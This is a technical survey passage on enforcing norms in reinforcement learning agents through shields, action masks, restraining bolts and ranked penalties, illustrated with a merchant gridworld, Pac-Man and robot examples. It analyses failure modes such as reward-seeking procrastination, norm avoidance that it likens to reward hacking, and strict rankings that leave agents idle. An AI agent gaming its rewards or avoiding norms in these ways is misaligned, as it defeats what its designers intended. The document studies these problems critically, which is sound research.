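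The fix leaves the trained Q estimates as they are and changes which action the agent takes. At each step, an answer set program generates sequences of up to k actions and checks each against everything the environment could do in that time. It selects the sequence with the lowest worst-case penalty, breaking ties in favor of the one the trained policy ranks highest. The agent takes the first action of that sequence, and the planning starts again. In the experiments, Adam and Eiter weighed penalties against rewards so that the agent would not get stuck when it had no compliant plan.

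Their first task was Gardener, a game in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a target and kills any plant or frog it steps on. The second was Pac-Man with the "vegan" ban on eating ghosts. In the results below, the planner considered only the area within five cells of the agent.

| Measure, average per game | Trained policy alone | Fix, one step ahead | Fix, six steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
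| Plants killed (1,000 plants, no frogs) | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Plants and frogs killed (250 of each) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Ghosts eaten (largest maze) | 2.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Games won (largest maze) | 81% | 78% | 88% |

Adam and Eiter point out that the normative supervisor is equivalent to their method with k = 1. In Pac-Man, a single step of planning removed most of the violations, and further steps mainly helped the agent win. In Gardener, planning six steps ahead instead of one cut the number of deaths by 55% without frogs and by about 44% with them. However, six-step planning with frogs took 6.5 seconds per move, while in Pac-Man it took at most 54 milliseconds.

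The third task used a network router with room for 18 packages. The router must not keep news for more than ten time steps, and it must not delete government content less than 20 steps old. Across five scenarios, the fix cut violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370 and violations of the government content norm from 287 to 88. All 88 came from one scenario, in which more government content arrived than the router could store.

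Adam and Eiter treat every norm as a "maintenance norm", which the agent must comply with at every time point. Their program accordingly derives that a plan is acceptable up to step t if step t and all earlier steps are acceptable. An achievement obligation does not fit this scheme, because a merchant on the road at noon has neither fulfilled nor violated the sundown norm.

Including the relevant history in the state, as in the router example, might avoid this problem. "Delete news within ten steps" is a duty with a deadline, but the router's state includes the age of each package, so the program can forbid news that is too old. The sundown norm could be handled the same way if the state included its automaton and the norm forbade the state "violated". The worst-case test would still fail, however, because all the merchant's moves might fail under any plan. Every plan would then have the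 same worst case, and the merchant would follow its trained preference for wood.

According to Neufeld and colleagues, *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) applies the original policy-fix method to agents that use neural networks instead of tables, and also builds the fixes directly into the agents' policies. The game was again Pac-Man. The new version still needs an abstract model and covers only maintenance obligations.

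### Masks that look at the past

If enforcing a norm requires remembering past states but not predicting later ones, a designer doesn't need the game or the planner. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione et al., 2024) uses formulas about the past to decide which actions are available. The main operator is "since". The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after it.

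In the earlier example of a zone where overtaking is forbidden, the mask would allow "overtake" only if this formula is true:

¬(¬end_sign S start_sign)

It is false from the first sign until the second. Evaluating it requires storing only one bit, not the whole trace, because φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago.

For the sundown norm, the formula "¬at_market S at_home" is true while the merchant still has to get to the market. Working out when to stop gathering wood still requires the calculation that a probabilistic shield does automatically.

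### Missing and mistaken models

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They consider it unavoidable, since nobody can know which actions are safe in a state without knowing roughly where those actions lead. Jansen and colleagues show that part of the model can come from observation, but a shield based on a wrong model can allow unsafe actions.

Suppose a designer watches the merchant make 20 moves and sees one failure. The estimated success rate is 0.95 instead of the true 0.9. Under this estimate, the chance of arriving after two idle steps is 0.956, so a shield with a threshold of 0.9 allows the second idle step and intervenes only at the third. At the true success rate, 20 moves include at most one failure 39% of the time, so a designer would often overestimate the rate by at least this much.

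A cautious designer could use the lowest success rate that fits the data. For one failure in 20 moves, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.75. At that rate, even a merchant that walks straight to the market has only an 83% chance of arriving in time, so the shield would always block it from stopping for wood. More data would narrow the gap between the two shields, but collecting it without a shield exposes the agent to the risks the shield is supposed to prevent.

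*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns shields based on a learned model, and cites work by Bethell and colleagues on shielding in "black-box" environments. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) study shielding for offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded experience and cannot try anything new.

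The labels can be wrong as well as the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) accounts for noisy sensor readings and adjusts the policy towards safer actions instead of rejecting some outright. If the camera data give a 70% probability that a pedestrian is at the crossing, such a shield can use that probability, while an ordinary shield needs a yes-or-no label.

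### Duties without a deadline

A shield built from a safety formula cannot enforce "go to the market some day", because no finite trace violates that norm. Adding probabilities doesn't help, because a merchant that can always walk to the market later could still stay in the wood forever, as under Makarova and Abbas's test.

The easiest remedy is to add a deadline, which turns the norm into a safety property but also makes it stricter. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes a shielding method meant to preserve liveness properties. GR(1) is a restricted part of linear temporal logic that can express requirements for something to happen infinitely often, provided the environment meets stated assumptions.

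### When every action leads to a violation

The original shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has no safe action to provide outside the winning region. If the model is correct, a shielded agent that starts inside the region never leaves it. But the pacifist merchant starts outside. It has to cross a dangerous area to leave home, so if it must leave, a violation is certain.

The relative shield of Jansen and colleagues always allows at least one action, but it doesn't guide the merchant here either. Once the merchant is in the dangerous area, it has already violated the ban on entering, so v is 1 for every action. Since δ × 1 is never more than 1, the shield allows every action, including fighting the bandits when the merchant ought to negotiate.

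A designer could compute a second shield for the duty to negotiate and switch to it after the violation, but every other duty that depends on a violation would also need its own shield. Policy fixes handle part of this problem more simply, because they add up penalties and can still rank a plan with one violation above a plan with three.

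## Teaching the norm through rewards and penalties

A shield depends on a model of the environment. A designer without one can still attach rewards to formulas and let the agent learn from them, as De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, proposed. They took the name from a device in Star Wars that keeps droids obedient. A restraining bolt is a pair:

⟨L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₙ, rₙ)}⟩

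L supplies the labels, and each LTLf formula φᵢ has a reward rᵢ. At every step where φᵢ is true of the trace so far, the agent receives rᵢ in addition to its task reward. The agent learns over the product MDP.

### One bolt for different agents

The agent and the bolt can use different information about the same world. In one test, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party has the locations of the people and the food, but no information about who anyone is or what they have already had. The bolt's labels include each guest's identity, age and items received, and its formula requires that every guest get one drink and one snack and that minors get no alcohol. The bolt gives the robot only the automaton's state and the rewards, so the same bolt would work with a different robot.

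De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton states, without the labels. One step of the proof needs an extra assumption, that the next labels are independent of the present ones given the states of the agent and the automaton. That was reasonable at the party, where the guests sat in fixed places and the robot could learn which seat not to bring beer to. If the guests changed seats every evening, the robot could not tell before serving a guest whether they were a minor, and a robot with access to the labels would do better.

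The other tests used Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and Sapientino, a children's game in which a robot visits coloured cells on a grid.

| Test | Rule in the bolt | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle can move and fire | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, paddle can only move | Clear the columns from left to right | 1 hour |
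| Sapientino, robot moves in any direction | Visit two cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, robot has to turn | Visit all three cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | 1 hour |
| Party with two guests | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

A shorter account, *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), also reports that two kinds of robot learned ten tasks in a game like Minecraft. The tasks involved collecting resources and using tools in the right order.

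The agents learned to follow the rules in all of these tests, but the training times are little evidence of reliability, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that training would always find a policy that followed the rule. They also state that the method does not guarantee compliance, even after training, since a bolt may require something the agent cannot do.

Most of these rules describe a task that can be finished. An episode stopped when the formula came true, when it could no longer come true, or when the agent ran out of steps, so the agent could not collect the same reward repeatedly.

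### Rewards for a norm that is not in force

An agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the trigger is absent. Robohub gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. If the car earns a reward at every step where "if pedestrians, then stop" is true, it earns that reward on every empty street. It might then learn to drive around empty streets instead of going to its destination.

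Neufeld and colleagues identified this problem in 2024. They prove that if the trigger never occurs, the automaton for the compliance specification is in a final state at every step, so the bolt gives a reward at every step. In their experiments, the merchant prolonged its runs to collect more rewards and got stuck in cycles.

They illustrate the problem on the small map from the introduction, with a norm that forbids extracting wood from trees:

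□(at_tree → ¬extract)

The bolt gives a reward of r for each step of compliance. The merchant can obey and take only the ore, or break the norm and take the wood as well. It can also stay in the dangerous cell where it starts and keep trying and failing to escape from the bandits. After 15 attempts its damage reaches the limit, and it loses 50 points.

| Plan | Task reward | Reward from the bolt |
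|---|---|---|
| Take only the ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Take the ore and the wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stay and try to escape | −50γ¹⁵ | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) |

For the first plan to beat the second, the loss of one payment at step 4 has to outweigh the value of the wood:

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

For the first plan to beat the third, the task has to be worth more than five extra payments:

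r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, r must be above 103.14 to stop the violation and below 59.99 to stop the stalling, so no reward does both. A different γ might help, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned it for the agent's task.

### Testing the two bounds

The value in the second row omits r only at step 4, when the merchant fells the tree, and includes it again from step 5 on. This does not follow from the formula. Once the merchant has extracted wood from a tree, "never extract wood from a tree" is false of the trace so far and stays false whatever the merchant does afterwards. The automaton remains in its rejecting state, and under the paper's definition the merchant receives r only when the automaton is in a final state.

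If the merchant loses every payment from step 4 onwards, the first bound becomes much lower:

r > (50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵) = 103.14 / 4.69 = 22.01

Any reward between about 22 and 60 would then make the first plan the best of the three. The printed values therefore depend on the automaton resetting after a violation. The paper introduces resets only in its next section, and only for formulas that describe violations. Its wording matches the printed values, since it describes the agent as rewarded at every step where it is not explicitly violating the norm. But its definitions give the lower bound.

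The upper bound of 59.99 also needs correcting, because it rules out only a merchant that never leaves. The merchant could also make a few pointless attempts to escape, then fight its way out and finish the job. Each attempt delays the task reward of 75.4 by one step, which reduces its value by about 7.5 points. It also adds one more reward at the end, worth rγ¹⁰, or 0.349r. Stalling therefore increases the merchant's total discounted reward when r is above 21.6.

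So any reward large enough to make the merchant leave the tree alone (above 22.0) is also large enough to make it stall (above 21.6), and it would make 14 failed attempts before setting off. The conclusion of Neufeld and colleagues holds in this example, but only narrowly. If the merchant also collected r in the step in which it unloads at the market, any reward between 19.8 and 24.0 would work.

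The problem comes more from giving the reward at every step than from rewarding compliance. The original bolt allows a label, "Done", that is true only when the episode ends, so the merchant could instead receive r once, at the end, and only if it had never felled a tree. Stalling would then only delay the reward, and any r above about 194 would be enough. However, a merchant that had already felled one tree would lose nothing more by felling another. A large final reward would also encourage the merchant to hurry and skip useful work.

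Neufeld and colleagues (2026) call the stalling "procrastination" and argue that a 2024 method by Xiao, Li and Wang is subject to it, because that method also rewards compliance with a temporal formula. They infer this from how the method assigns rewards, not from experiments.

### Penalties for violations

The solution that Neufeld and colleagues chose is the normative restraining bolt, which replaces each compliance specification with a violation specification and each reward with a penalty:

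⟨L, {(ψ₁, −r₁), …, (ψₙ, −rₙ)}⟩

The bolt now gives nothing to an agent whose norms are not in force. On the small map, taking only the ore is worth 75.4 and staying in the dangerous cell is worth −10.3, whatever the penalty r. Taking the wood as well is worth 143.0 − rγ⁴. Any penalty above 103.14 therefore makes the merchant obey, and there is no upper limit on the penalty that could conflict with this minimum.

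Neufeld and colleagues connect this to a proposal that the logician Alan Ross Anderson made in 1958. Anderson reduced obligation to necessity and a sanction, S:

O(p) = □(¬p → S)

Here □ means "necessarily", not "always". Some of the earlier logics use violation markers based on the same idea. The bolt represents the sanction S as a number.

That number makes the sanction useful to a learner, but it also lets the learner weigh the sanction against the gain from a violation. In Anderson's logic, someone who accepts the sanction has still failed in their duty. A reward-maximising merchant subtracts the penalty from what the violation earns, and would take the wood if it were worth more than the penalty. How well the penalty enforces a norm therefore depends on its size. Neufeld and colleagues found their penalties by trial and error, and Tulcan (2026), in *Built to Behave*, gives this as the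 reason for a later version that computes them.

Separate penalties also solve the problem LTL had with contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to kill gently. With a bolt, an agent incurs two penalties for killing violently, one for killing gently, and none for not killing. This gives the ranking that the two norms were meant to express.

Exceptions work by cancellation. Suppose the bolt contains (◇(p ∧ q), −r), which penalises p when q is true. To permit p when s is also true, the designer adds a second pair with a positive reward:

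(◇(p ∧ q ∧ s), r)

When the exception applies, the agent loses r and gains r in the same step. The designer can leave the original norm as it is.

The reward for an exception cancels the penalty for a violation only if both formulas come true in the same step. Suppose a merchant is allowed to arrive after sundown if bandits have attacked it, and the bolt gives the reward for this exception at the time of the attack. A merchant that meets bandits at noon and still reaches the market before sundown would keep the reward without receiving a penalty, so it would learn to look for bandits. For a norm with a deadline, the bolt should reward the exception only in the step in which the violation happens.

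### Resetting the automaton

Once the automaton for a violation specification reaches its final state, it stays there. The merchant would therefore receive a penalty at every later step for felling one tree, and no additional penalty for felling a second. To avoid this, Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation. In 2025, they built the reset rules into the definition of the product MDP.

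For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its initial state. Under the sundown norm, a merchant still on the road at sunset receives one penalty. A merchant at home after dark receives a penalty at every step, as it would in DeoTEL.

For maintenance obligations, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. If an airline passenger unbuckles twice while the seat-belt sign is on, the automaton is still in "pending" the second time and detects both lapses. If it had returned to its initial state, it would have missed the second lapse, since the sign does not light up again. A passenger who leaves the belt off for ten steps receives ten penalties.

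Taken literally, this rule fails both when the duty begins and when it ends. If the belt is already off when the sign lights up, the automaton returns to "idle", its state just before the violation, so the passenger is penalized once and can then stay unbuckled. If the belt comes off in the same step in which the sign turns off, the automaton returns to "pending" although the duty has ended, and the passenger is penalized again at every later step without a belt. Sending the automaton to "pending" if the deadline has not yet come, and to "idle" if it has, would prevent both errors.

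### Three sets of norms for the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative bolt on the full map, with 5,000 training episodes for each set of norms.

| Norms | Formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | ◇ at_danger | −5 |
| Pacifist | ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | −120 |
| Environmentally friendly | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) | −100 |
| Environmentally friendly | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | +100 |
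| Early | ◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)) | −50 |

The pacifist merchant crossed the first dangerous area, handed its goods to the bandits there, and went around the second, although the second would have given it more resources. Neither LTL standard produced this path. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the path also depends on the resets, because without them the merchant would have incurred the same penalty whether or not it entered the second area.

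It is less clear how much the 5-point penalty contributed. In the small example, extracting a single resource earns ten times as much. The main deterrent may have been that a merchant entering the second area would have had to give up its goods again or lose 120 points for refusing. The paper reports no run without the 5-point penalty, which would have settled the matter. For this test, the environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so the result does not show that the merchant would have chosen to cross the first area.

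Under the environmentally friendly norms, the merchant extracted wood exactly once, when it had none.

The third test used the sundown norm, which the normative supervisor could not express. The merchant gave up the most profitable route and took a shorter one that brought it to the market by sunset. It learned this without a model of the environment and without being told how many detours it had time for. But the result comes from one map and one penalty, and Neufeld and colleagues show only one learned path for each set of norms, without reporting how often training finds it.

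### Penalties that come late

A penalty of 50 was enough on that map, but it might not be on a map where sunset comes later. A penalty P that falls n steps ahead lowers the present value of an action by only γⁿP. To outweigh an immediate gain g, it has to satisfy:

P > g/γⁿ

The table shows how large the penalty must be to outweigh a gain of 10.

| Steps until the penalty | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
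|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 82 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 1,940 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 27.3 | 11.1 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a penalty of 100 does not deter the merchant from gaining 10 points now if the violation is 22 or more steps away. The merchant has learned the norm and can predict the violation correctly, but discounting reduces the penalty to less than 10 points. This effect almost disappears at 0.999, the discount factor De Giacomo and colleagues used in their tests.

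Raising the penalty makes the agent too cautious about violations that are only a few steps away. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer sets the penalty at 2,000, which is enough to outweigh a gain of 10 when the violation is 50 steps away. A 1% chance of a violation in the next step lowers the expected return by 18, so the agent will give up a gain of 10 to avoid it. If the state includes a clock, the designer could let the penalty grow by a factor of 1/γ for each step since the trigger. Its discounted value at the time of the trigger would then be the same whenever the violation came, but after 50 steps the penalty would be about 194 times its original size.

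Discounting also limits what can be proved about compliance. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal for every norm separately minimises the discounted count of violations of each one. Such a policy exists only if the norms do not conflict. With γ at 0.9, one violation after 10 steps adds 0.35 to this count, while two violations after 20 and 21 steps add only 0.23. An agent that had to choose would therefore commit the two later violations to avoid the earlier one.

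Late penalties are also hard to learn from, because the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to them. De Giacomo and colleagues made this easier with a form of reward shaping that gives part of a reward early, as the automaton advances. Standard reward shaping speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, so it can help the merchant discover a distant penalty but cannot make the merchant weigh it more heavily.

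### Rewarding several temporal norms separately

Early rewards cause another problem when several norms govern the order of actions. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) trained a simulated robot to buy a pack of batteries. It has to pick up the batteries, pay at the cash register and leave through the door, in that order. At each step, their system classifies each norm as fulfilled, violated or, if it is neither, neutral. The robot gets the reward for moving a norm from neutral to fulfilled only once, so it cannot earn more by waiting.

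Tomic and colleagues argue that such rewards can trap the agent in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. For example, a robot that pays first, then picks up the batteries and leaves, breaks one temporal norm but follows the other four norms in the experiment. With a reward of 0.2 for each norm, it gets 0.8. Doing everything in the right order would earn 1.0, plus another 1.0 for full compliance. But to discover this, the robot has to rearrange a long sequence of actions, and most partial changes lose some of the rewards it already gets.

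One remedy stops all further rewards after a violation, and the other restarts the episode. Each was tested in ten training trials of up to four million steps in a shop with 13 items. Performance improved steadily with both, and restarting did slightly better, though some trials had not reached a near-optimal policy when training ended. In an earlier experiment with only one norm about order, robots rewarded only for full compliance had failed in almost every trial.

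The comparison shows that separate rewards with a remedy help the robot learn. Tomic and colleagues did not test separate rewards without a remedy, so the comparison leaves open whether the local optimum occurs in practice.

A normative bolt avoids part of the problem because it does not reward an agent for keeping other norms after breaking one. But it should not be combined with either remedy if some duties arise only from violations. For example, if the episode restarted whenever the pacifist merchant entered a dangerous area, the merchant would never learn to hand over its goods there.

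## Ranking norms that conflict

Two norms that are each easy to keep can become impossible to keep together. Suppose the merchant ought to reach the market before sundown and also stay out of dangerous areas. A short route takes six moves and crosses a dangerous cell, a long route takes eight and avoids it, and every move succeeds. The sun is down from step 10, so the merchant has nine actions. If it stops once for wood before the routes divide, it still has time for the long route. After a second stop it has seven actions left, which is enough only for the short route. It has broken neither norm, and may not break one for several more steps, but it can now keep only one or the other. After a fourth stop the norms no longer conflict, because the merchant will be late on either route and has no reason to enter the dangerous cell.

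An agent with fixed penalties weighs them against each other and against its task reward, and may not behave as the designer wanted. Several methods therefore start from a ranking of the norms by importance.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict as a case in which φ and ψ are each obligatory but cannot both hold. In simple deontic logics, one such conflict makes everything obligatory. Planning to maximize the chance of satisfying all the norms at once doesn't help either, because if that chance is zero, every policy achieves the maximum. A robot that breaks one norm once then ranks no lower than one that breaks all of them forever.

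Their solution is to let the agent suspend norms. A norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is an LTL formula and w is a positive weight. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton ignores the labels of the step and stays in its present state, and the agent pays w. The cost of a whole run is:

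Viol = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy every formula apart from the suspended steps.

If the merchant is going to be late, the automaton for the sundown norm will move from "pending" to "violated" at sunset. The merchant could prevent this by suspending the norm at every step of the night, incurring the penalty w each time. It could also incur w only once by suspending the norm in the step when it was at home, so that the automaton never registers the trigger and stays in "idle". It can do this even after an unexpected delay, because at each step it reconsiders which past steps to count as suspended and picks the option with the lowest total penalty.

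Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who wandered between them. The robot had up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), don't get damaged (200), and don't injure people or let them come to harm (40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

| Situation | What the robot chose | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
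|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot | Wait three steps until it evaporates | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass that could injure the person | Vacuum it | 200 | Leave it for even one step | At least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the person may be on the phone | Warn the person and leave the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

In a fourth scenario, the robot had only the cleaning norm. It could not always follow this norm because the person kept making messes and the robot's battery ran down. It suspended the norm now and then to recharge, since with a dead battery it would have to suspend the norm forever.

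The last row of the table depends on the discount factor, although the choices look sensible. Interrupting the call accounts for only 3.96 of the 103.96. The other 100 is the penalty for a room that stays dirty forever, which is 1/(1 − 0.99). With a discount factor of 0.999 it would be 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass, even though the norms and their weights were the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less. They point out that the average penalty per step is no better, because any violation that eventually stops adds nothing to it.

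The planner needs the transition probabilities, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, each ordinary action comes in 16 versions, one for each combination of kept and suspended norms. The weights also allow many lesser violations to outweigh a greater one. With weights of 200 for each step of damage to itself and 40,000 for harm to a person, the robot would let one person come to harm to avoid 201 steps of damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a lexicographic order, in which no number of lesser violations outweighs a greater one, as an alternative for future work.

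### Penalties computed from a ranking

Neufeld and colleagues adopted such an order in 2025. Their ordered normative restraining bolt has no penalties at all, only violation specifications and a ranking:

⟨L, {φ₁, …, φ_N}, >⟩

Each norm becomes a separate objective with its own Q estimates, which go down by one for each violation. The agent should first keep only the policies with the fewest discounted violations of the top norm, then narrow those to the ones with the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on down the list, using the task reward last. At least one policy always remains, even when the norms conflict.

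The agent does not apply the ranking directly when it learns. A preprocessing step turns the ranking into penalties:

1. Compute the convex hull of the policies, which here means every policy that is best for some choice of positive penalties.
2. Find the policy in this set that comes first in the ranking.
3. Use linear programming to find the penalties with the smallest total that make this policy beat every other one by a small margin.
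4. Train the agent with those penalties by ordinary Q-learning.

In the main test, the sundown norm ranked above the ban on dangerous areas, and the only way to the market ran through a dangerous cell. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing sundown and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, arrived before dark, and avoided the second area even though the route through it had more resources.

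The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty because a norm's penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking it. As a simplified example without discounting, let r₁ be the penalty for being late and r₂ the penalty for each dangerous area.

| Plan | Times late | Dangerous areas | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 | −r₁ |
| Cross one dangerous area | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 − r₂ |
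| Cross both | 0 | 2 | 80 | 80 − 2r₂ |

The ranking selects the second plan, which is on time and enters as little danger as possible. This plan beats the third if r₂ > 50, because the second area is worth 50 points. It beats the first if the sundown penalty r₁ > r₂ − 30, because the task already gives the merchant 30 points for going to market. If r₂ is just above 50, r₁ only has to be a little above 20.

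In the actual test, the penalties differ by 42, so something other than the sundown penalty must help push the merchant through the first dangerous area. The task reward may do this. The small sundown penalty may also add up, because a merchant at home after dark violates the sundown norm at every step.

The same example shows how fragile these penalties are. When r₁ is exactly 20 and r₂ exactly 50, all three plans are worth −20, which is why the linear program needs a margin. If a cautious designer raises r₂ to 60 and leaves r₁ at 20, the merchant stays at home and breaks the more important norm. It also stays at home if the market stops giving its 30-point reward, because the sundown penalty depended on that reward. The penalties enforce the ranking only for the environment and task rewards used to compute them.

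That computation takes a lot of time and memory. The convex hull can contain as many as |Act|^|S| policies, and computing the penalties for two norms on the merchant's small map took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. The computation also relies on a form of value iteration, which needs the transition probabilities, so whoever sets the penalties must have a model even though the merchant then learns without one.

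To save time, the implementation compares policies only from the starting state. This is enough for every state the chosen policy can reach, but the penalties might not enforce the ranking if someone moved the merchant to a part of the map it would never visit on its own.

### What the guarantee counts

The ranking compares discounted counts of violations, and these can differ greatly from ordinary counts. With γ at 0.9, one violation now counts as 1. An agent that commits a violation at every step from step 22 onward, forever, has a discounted count of:

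0.9²² / (1 − 0.9) = 0.985

By this measure, endless violations starting at step 22 are better than a single violation now. Raising γ to 0.99 only moves the threshold to step 459.

Discounting causes more trouble in a strict ranking than in a weighted sum. Suppose an agent must break its top norm once but can delay doing so from step 5 to step 6. The delay lowers the discounted count of violations from 0.590 to 0.531. Since no loss on a lower norm can outweigh any gain on a higher one, the agent should accept any number of lesser violations for that delay. A weighted sum would limit how many it accepts.

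This problem affects bans that the merchant could break at any time, such as the ban on dangerous areas, but it mostly doesn't affect the sundown norm, because the merchant cannot choose when the sun sets.

### Violated duties and changing norms

Neufeld and colleagues also recomputed the penalties for the pacifist merchant, which should avoid danger but must hand over its goods if bandits attack it there. The penalty for entering danger changed from a hand-picked 5 to 2.9, and the penalty for refusing to negotiate changed from a hand-picked 120 to 67.7. The order of the two norms made no difference. As before, the environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, and it gave up its goods in the first area and went around the second.

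These figures partly settle whether the small penalty for entering does anything, since the linear program would have made a useless penalty almost zero. Perhaps a higher penalty for refusing would also have kept the merchant out of the second area, and the program returned 2.9 because this gave a smaller total.

Separate Q estimates make it possible to suspend a norm and restore it later without training again. The agent chooses its action by this sum:

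Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ × f(φᵢ, t) × Qᵢ(s, a)

Here f(φᵢ, t) is 1 if norm i is in force at time t and 0 otherwise. A change may require new penalties, but the linear program can reuse the convex hull, which takes the most computation.

In the test, a norm banned the merchant from felling trees, with a penalty of 88.1 for violations. A permission worth +88.1 allowed anyone without wood to fell trees, but only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree standing, felled the second once the permission was active, and then obeyed the ban again.

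That change was easy to handle because the permission concerned a single action. Each Q estimate is based on the later behavior the agent learned in training. Suppose a ban on entering a forest lapses, and the best wood is three steps inside. The estimate for the first step may be based on the merchant turning straight back, as it learned to do under the ban. The step then appears to waste time, so the merchant never discovers the wood. Dropping a norm from the sum stops the penalty at once but doesn't necessarily give the best policy under the remaining norms.

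Exceptions also give an agent a reason to create the conditions for them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways the designer did not intend. A merchant with wood could throw it away to regain permission to fell a tree. The merchant would have violated no norm, so even ranking the ban highest would not prevent this. In the merchant game, the penalty for unloading away from the market discourages throwing wood away, but that penalty is part of the task, not the norms.

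### Ranking with uncertain estimates

An agent could skip the penalties and apply the ranking directly to its Q estimates, using each lower norm only to break ties on the higher ones. But learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so the lower norms would almost never affect the agent's choice.

Suppose two roads to the market each carry a 10% risk of attack, but after many trips the merchant estimates 9.6% for the first and 10.3% for the second. It will then always take the first, even if doing so breaks three lesser norms and taking the second breaks none. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) studies the simplest version of this problem, a repeated choice among options with several ranked rewards. A learner can find out with high probability which option does better on the second objective, but it can never be sure that this option is the best under the ranking. It can still learn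 to choose options that are nearly the best.

The usual remedy is to allow some slack. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the policies that survive each stage of the ranking as:

Πᵢ₊₁ = {π ∈ Πᵢ : max Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

Jᵢ(π) is how well policy π does on objective i, the maximum is over the policies still in Πᵢ, and εᵢ is the permitted shortfall. If every εᵢ is 0, the ranking is strict.

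This slack applies to whole policies, but an agent that picks one action at a time needs a tolerance at each step. Small shortfalls can then accumulate. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 expected violations per step can add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 expected violation.

In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schiehl (2023) tried a tolerance of this kind in Pac-Man. Under a strict ranking, Neufeld's Pac-Man had never left its starting point. Schiehl's agent estimated Q with a neural network and learned about violations from the normative supervisor.

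| Maze | Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one ghost | No norms | 94.5% | 993 |
| Small, one ghost | Norm first, with tolerance | 95.0% | 1.2 |
| Full size, two ghosts | No norms | 17.1% | 1,080 |
| Full size, two ghosts | Norm first, with tolerance | 3.0% | 1,188 |

In the small maze the ranking did no harm. In the full-sized maze the agent ate more ghosts than one with no norms. The agent without norms also played badly there, so the ranking cannot be the only cause. The tolerance may also have contributed. According to the thesis, it rose to 1 for the norm by the end of training. The penalty for eating a ghost is one point, so an agent with accurate estimates would have been allowed to take an action that was certain to lead to eating one. That might explain the result in the full-sized maze, but it is hard to reconcile with the result in the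 small one.

To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, Schiehl also built a tiny maze in which Pac-Man could not win. Eating any ghost broke one norm, and eating the blue ghost also broke a second. A table-based agent with the same kind of ranking stood still and lost without eating anything. When Schiehl allowed it to move only east or west, it had to eat a ghost either way, and it ate the orange one every time.

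### The car that never leaves the garage

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) object to strict ranking itself, as well as to the difficulty of learning it. If a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions, a strict ranking keeps it parked and makes it ignore its passenger, because every trip carries some risk of a collision, however small, and staying in the garage carries none.

They replace the ranking with a score for whole policies, which a designer can adapt. Their own version is:

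ζ = E[G / G_max] + Σ b^k(i) × E[1 − vᵢ / vᵢ^max]

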